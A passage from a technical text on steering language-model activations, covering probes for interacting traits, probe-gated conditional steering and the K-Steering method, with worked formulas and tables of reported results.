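A successful linear probe for traits therefore does not rule out an interaction, because it may be reading a direction for the combination. To test for such a direction, a team can train a linear probe to detect when exactly one of the two traits is present, using equal numbers of examples of all four combinations. If the probe scores well above 75% on new wordings, the activations contain more than two separate trait scores. The team would then need to steer along the new direction to learn whether it affects harmful behaviour.

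These directions can also weaken an ordinary trait probe. Suppose a team trains a callousness probe only on careful models. In that data, the XOR of callousness and carelessness always matches callousness, so the probe puts weight on both directions. In careless models the XOR is reversed, so its direction pushes the score toward the wrong answer. If both directions vary equally, the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR direction varies half as much, a probe built from the difference in means has a score proportional to $1+0.25$ on careful models and $1-0.25$ on careless ones, so it still works but with a margin 40% smaller. Training on all four combinations avoids the problem for these two traits.

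### Steering only when a probe fires

Conditional steering adds a vector only when a probe detects the state in which the vector helps. A basic version takes three steps:

1. Train a probe $g$ on activations from the steering layer or an earlier one.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ on validation requests, according to the cost of each kind of mistake.
3. At every token, add the vector if the score is above the threshold: $h'=h+\alpha v$ if $g(h)>t$, and $h'=h$ otherwise.

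Even when the probe and the vector are both linear, the intervention is nonlinear because the shift depends on $h$. It can therefore add carefulness only when the model is kind. In the earlier crossover example, this lowered the share of harmful answers from 15% to 12%.

Those 12% assume a perfect probe. If the probe fires in a share $d$ of kind states and, wrongly, in a share $f$ of callous ones, the harmful-response rate in percent is

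$$15-3d+5f.$$

With $d=.9$, the rate is 12.8% at $f=.1$, which keeps most of the benefit, but the benefit is gone at $f=.54$. The probe also has to work on inputs unlike its training data. A probe that fails on long prompts, as the linear Gemini probe did, would leave the model unsteered on those prompts.

A linear probe adds only about 4,000 multiplications per token. The harder work is collecting labelled examples of every state, choosing a threshold for each model, and checking what happens when the vector switches on and off mid-answer. A gate that varies the strength smoothly avoids abrupt changes. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, MAT-Steer, which learns how strongly to apply each attribute's vector at each token. The paper does not compare its own method with MAT-Steer.

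### Following the gradient of a nonlinear classifier

Their method, K-Steering, has no stored vectors. It works out a direction for each activation by calculating which small change would most improve a classifier's output. The four-parameter probe shows what this adds. The gradient of its score, which is the direction that raises predicted harm fastest, is

$$(b_1+b_3s_2)\,v_1+(b_2+b_3s_1)\,v_2.$$

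If $b_3$ is zero, the gradient is $b_1v_1+b_2v_2$ for every input, and moving against it is ordinary additive steering. Otherwise, the right amount of each trait vector depends on the level of the other trait. Suppose $v_1$ represents carefulness and $v_2$ callousness, with $b_1=-0.2$ and $b_3=0.6$. The method adds carefulness to reduce harm when the callousness score is 0, but subtracts it when the score is 1, because the coefficient on $v_1$ rises to $-0.2+0.6=0.4$.

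Oozeer and colleagues use a more flexible classifier:

1. Train a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units to recognise $K$ attributes from activations at one layer.
2. Choose the attributes to encourage and the attributes to avoid.
3. Define a loss $\mathcal L$ as the average score of the attributes to avoid minus the average score of those to encourage.
4. Change the activations by $-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L$. Stop there, or recompute the gradient and take further, smaller steps.

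They tested it on six conversational tones and ten debating styles in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Additive steering averaged the single-attribute vectors. For both methods, the team searched for the largest strength at which a judge still found the text coherent, so the averaged vectors were not simply too weak. They then measured how much steering raised the probability that a separate classifier, reading the final layer, gave to the target attributes. The table shows averages over the five combinations of model and dataset.

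| Attributes steered at once | K-Steering | Averaged vectors | Difference (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .42 | .18 | .24 |
| 2 | .19 | .14 | .06 |
| 3 | .08 | .04 | .04 |

K-Steering did better on average, but its advantage was largest with a single attribute, where there is nothing to combine. The results are therefore weak evidence that interactions between attributes limited the additive method. In one case, pairs of tones in Mistral-7B, averaged vectors did better (.12 against .09).

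The outcome measure also favours K-Steering, because the classifier that scores the results has the same design as the classifier whose gradient K-Steering follows. Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the text in the 15 cases where the classifier's scores differed most between the methods. The judge chose K-Steering in ten. With three attributes at once, it chose averaged vectors in three of five cases. When the team steered at every layer, neither method was clearly better.

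On 171 MMLU questions, K-Steering did not change average accuracy, while averaged vectors lowered it by up to 4.5 points. This may mean that the method does little harm to general ability, or that it hardly affected answers to multiple-choice questions.

For a model of width 4,096, a classifier of this design has about 1.1 million weights. Each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier at every token, which is negligible next to the computation in a model with billions of parameters. Tuning takes far more compute. Oozeer and colleagues report that searching over strengths and numbers of steps took several orders of magnitude more compute than the baselines, and they could test multi-step steering on only a few combinations. The method also inherits the classifier's mistakes. Following the gradient can lead to activations that the classifier scores as safe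 although the model's behaviour has not changed, so an engineer has to check the model's answers directly.

### Which finding would justify which method

A property can be easy to detect but hard to control, so a better probe alone does not justify more complicated steering. Each method should also steer better than the best fixed weighted sum of vectors at the same coherence. This baseline should be strong and include Sequential Adaptive Steering, which trains its vectors to work together but still adds the same ones every time.

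| Finding on new requests and wordings | Method it would justify |
|---|---|
| A fixed weighted sum of trait vectors lowers harm in all four trait combinations | Additive steering with those vectors |
| A linear probe reads the combination, and subtracting its direction lowers harm while leaving both traits in place | Additive steering with one extra vector |
| A vector lowers harm in one state and raises it in another, a probe can tell the states apart, and no fixed sum does as well | Conditional steering |
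| Products improve the probe on new trait pairs, the best correction varies gradually with the activation, and following the gradient lowers harm more than a simple gate does | K-Steering or a similar method |
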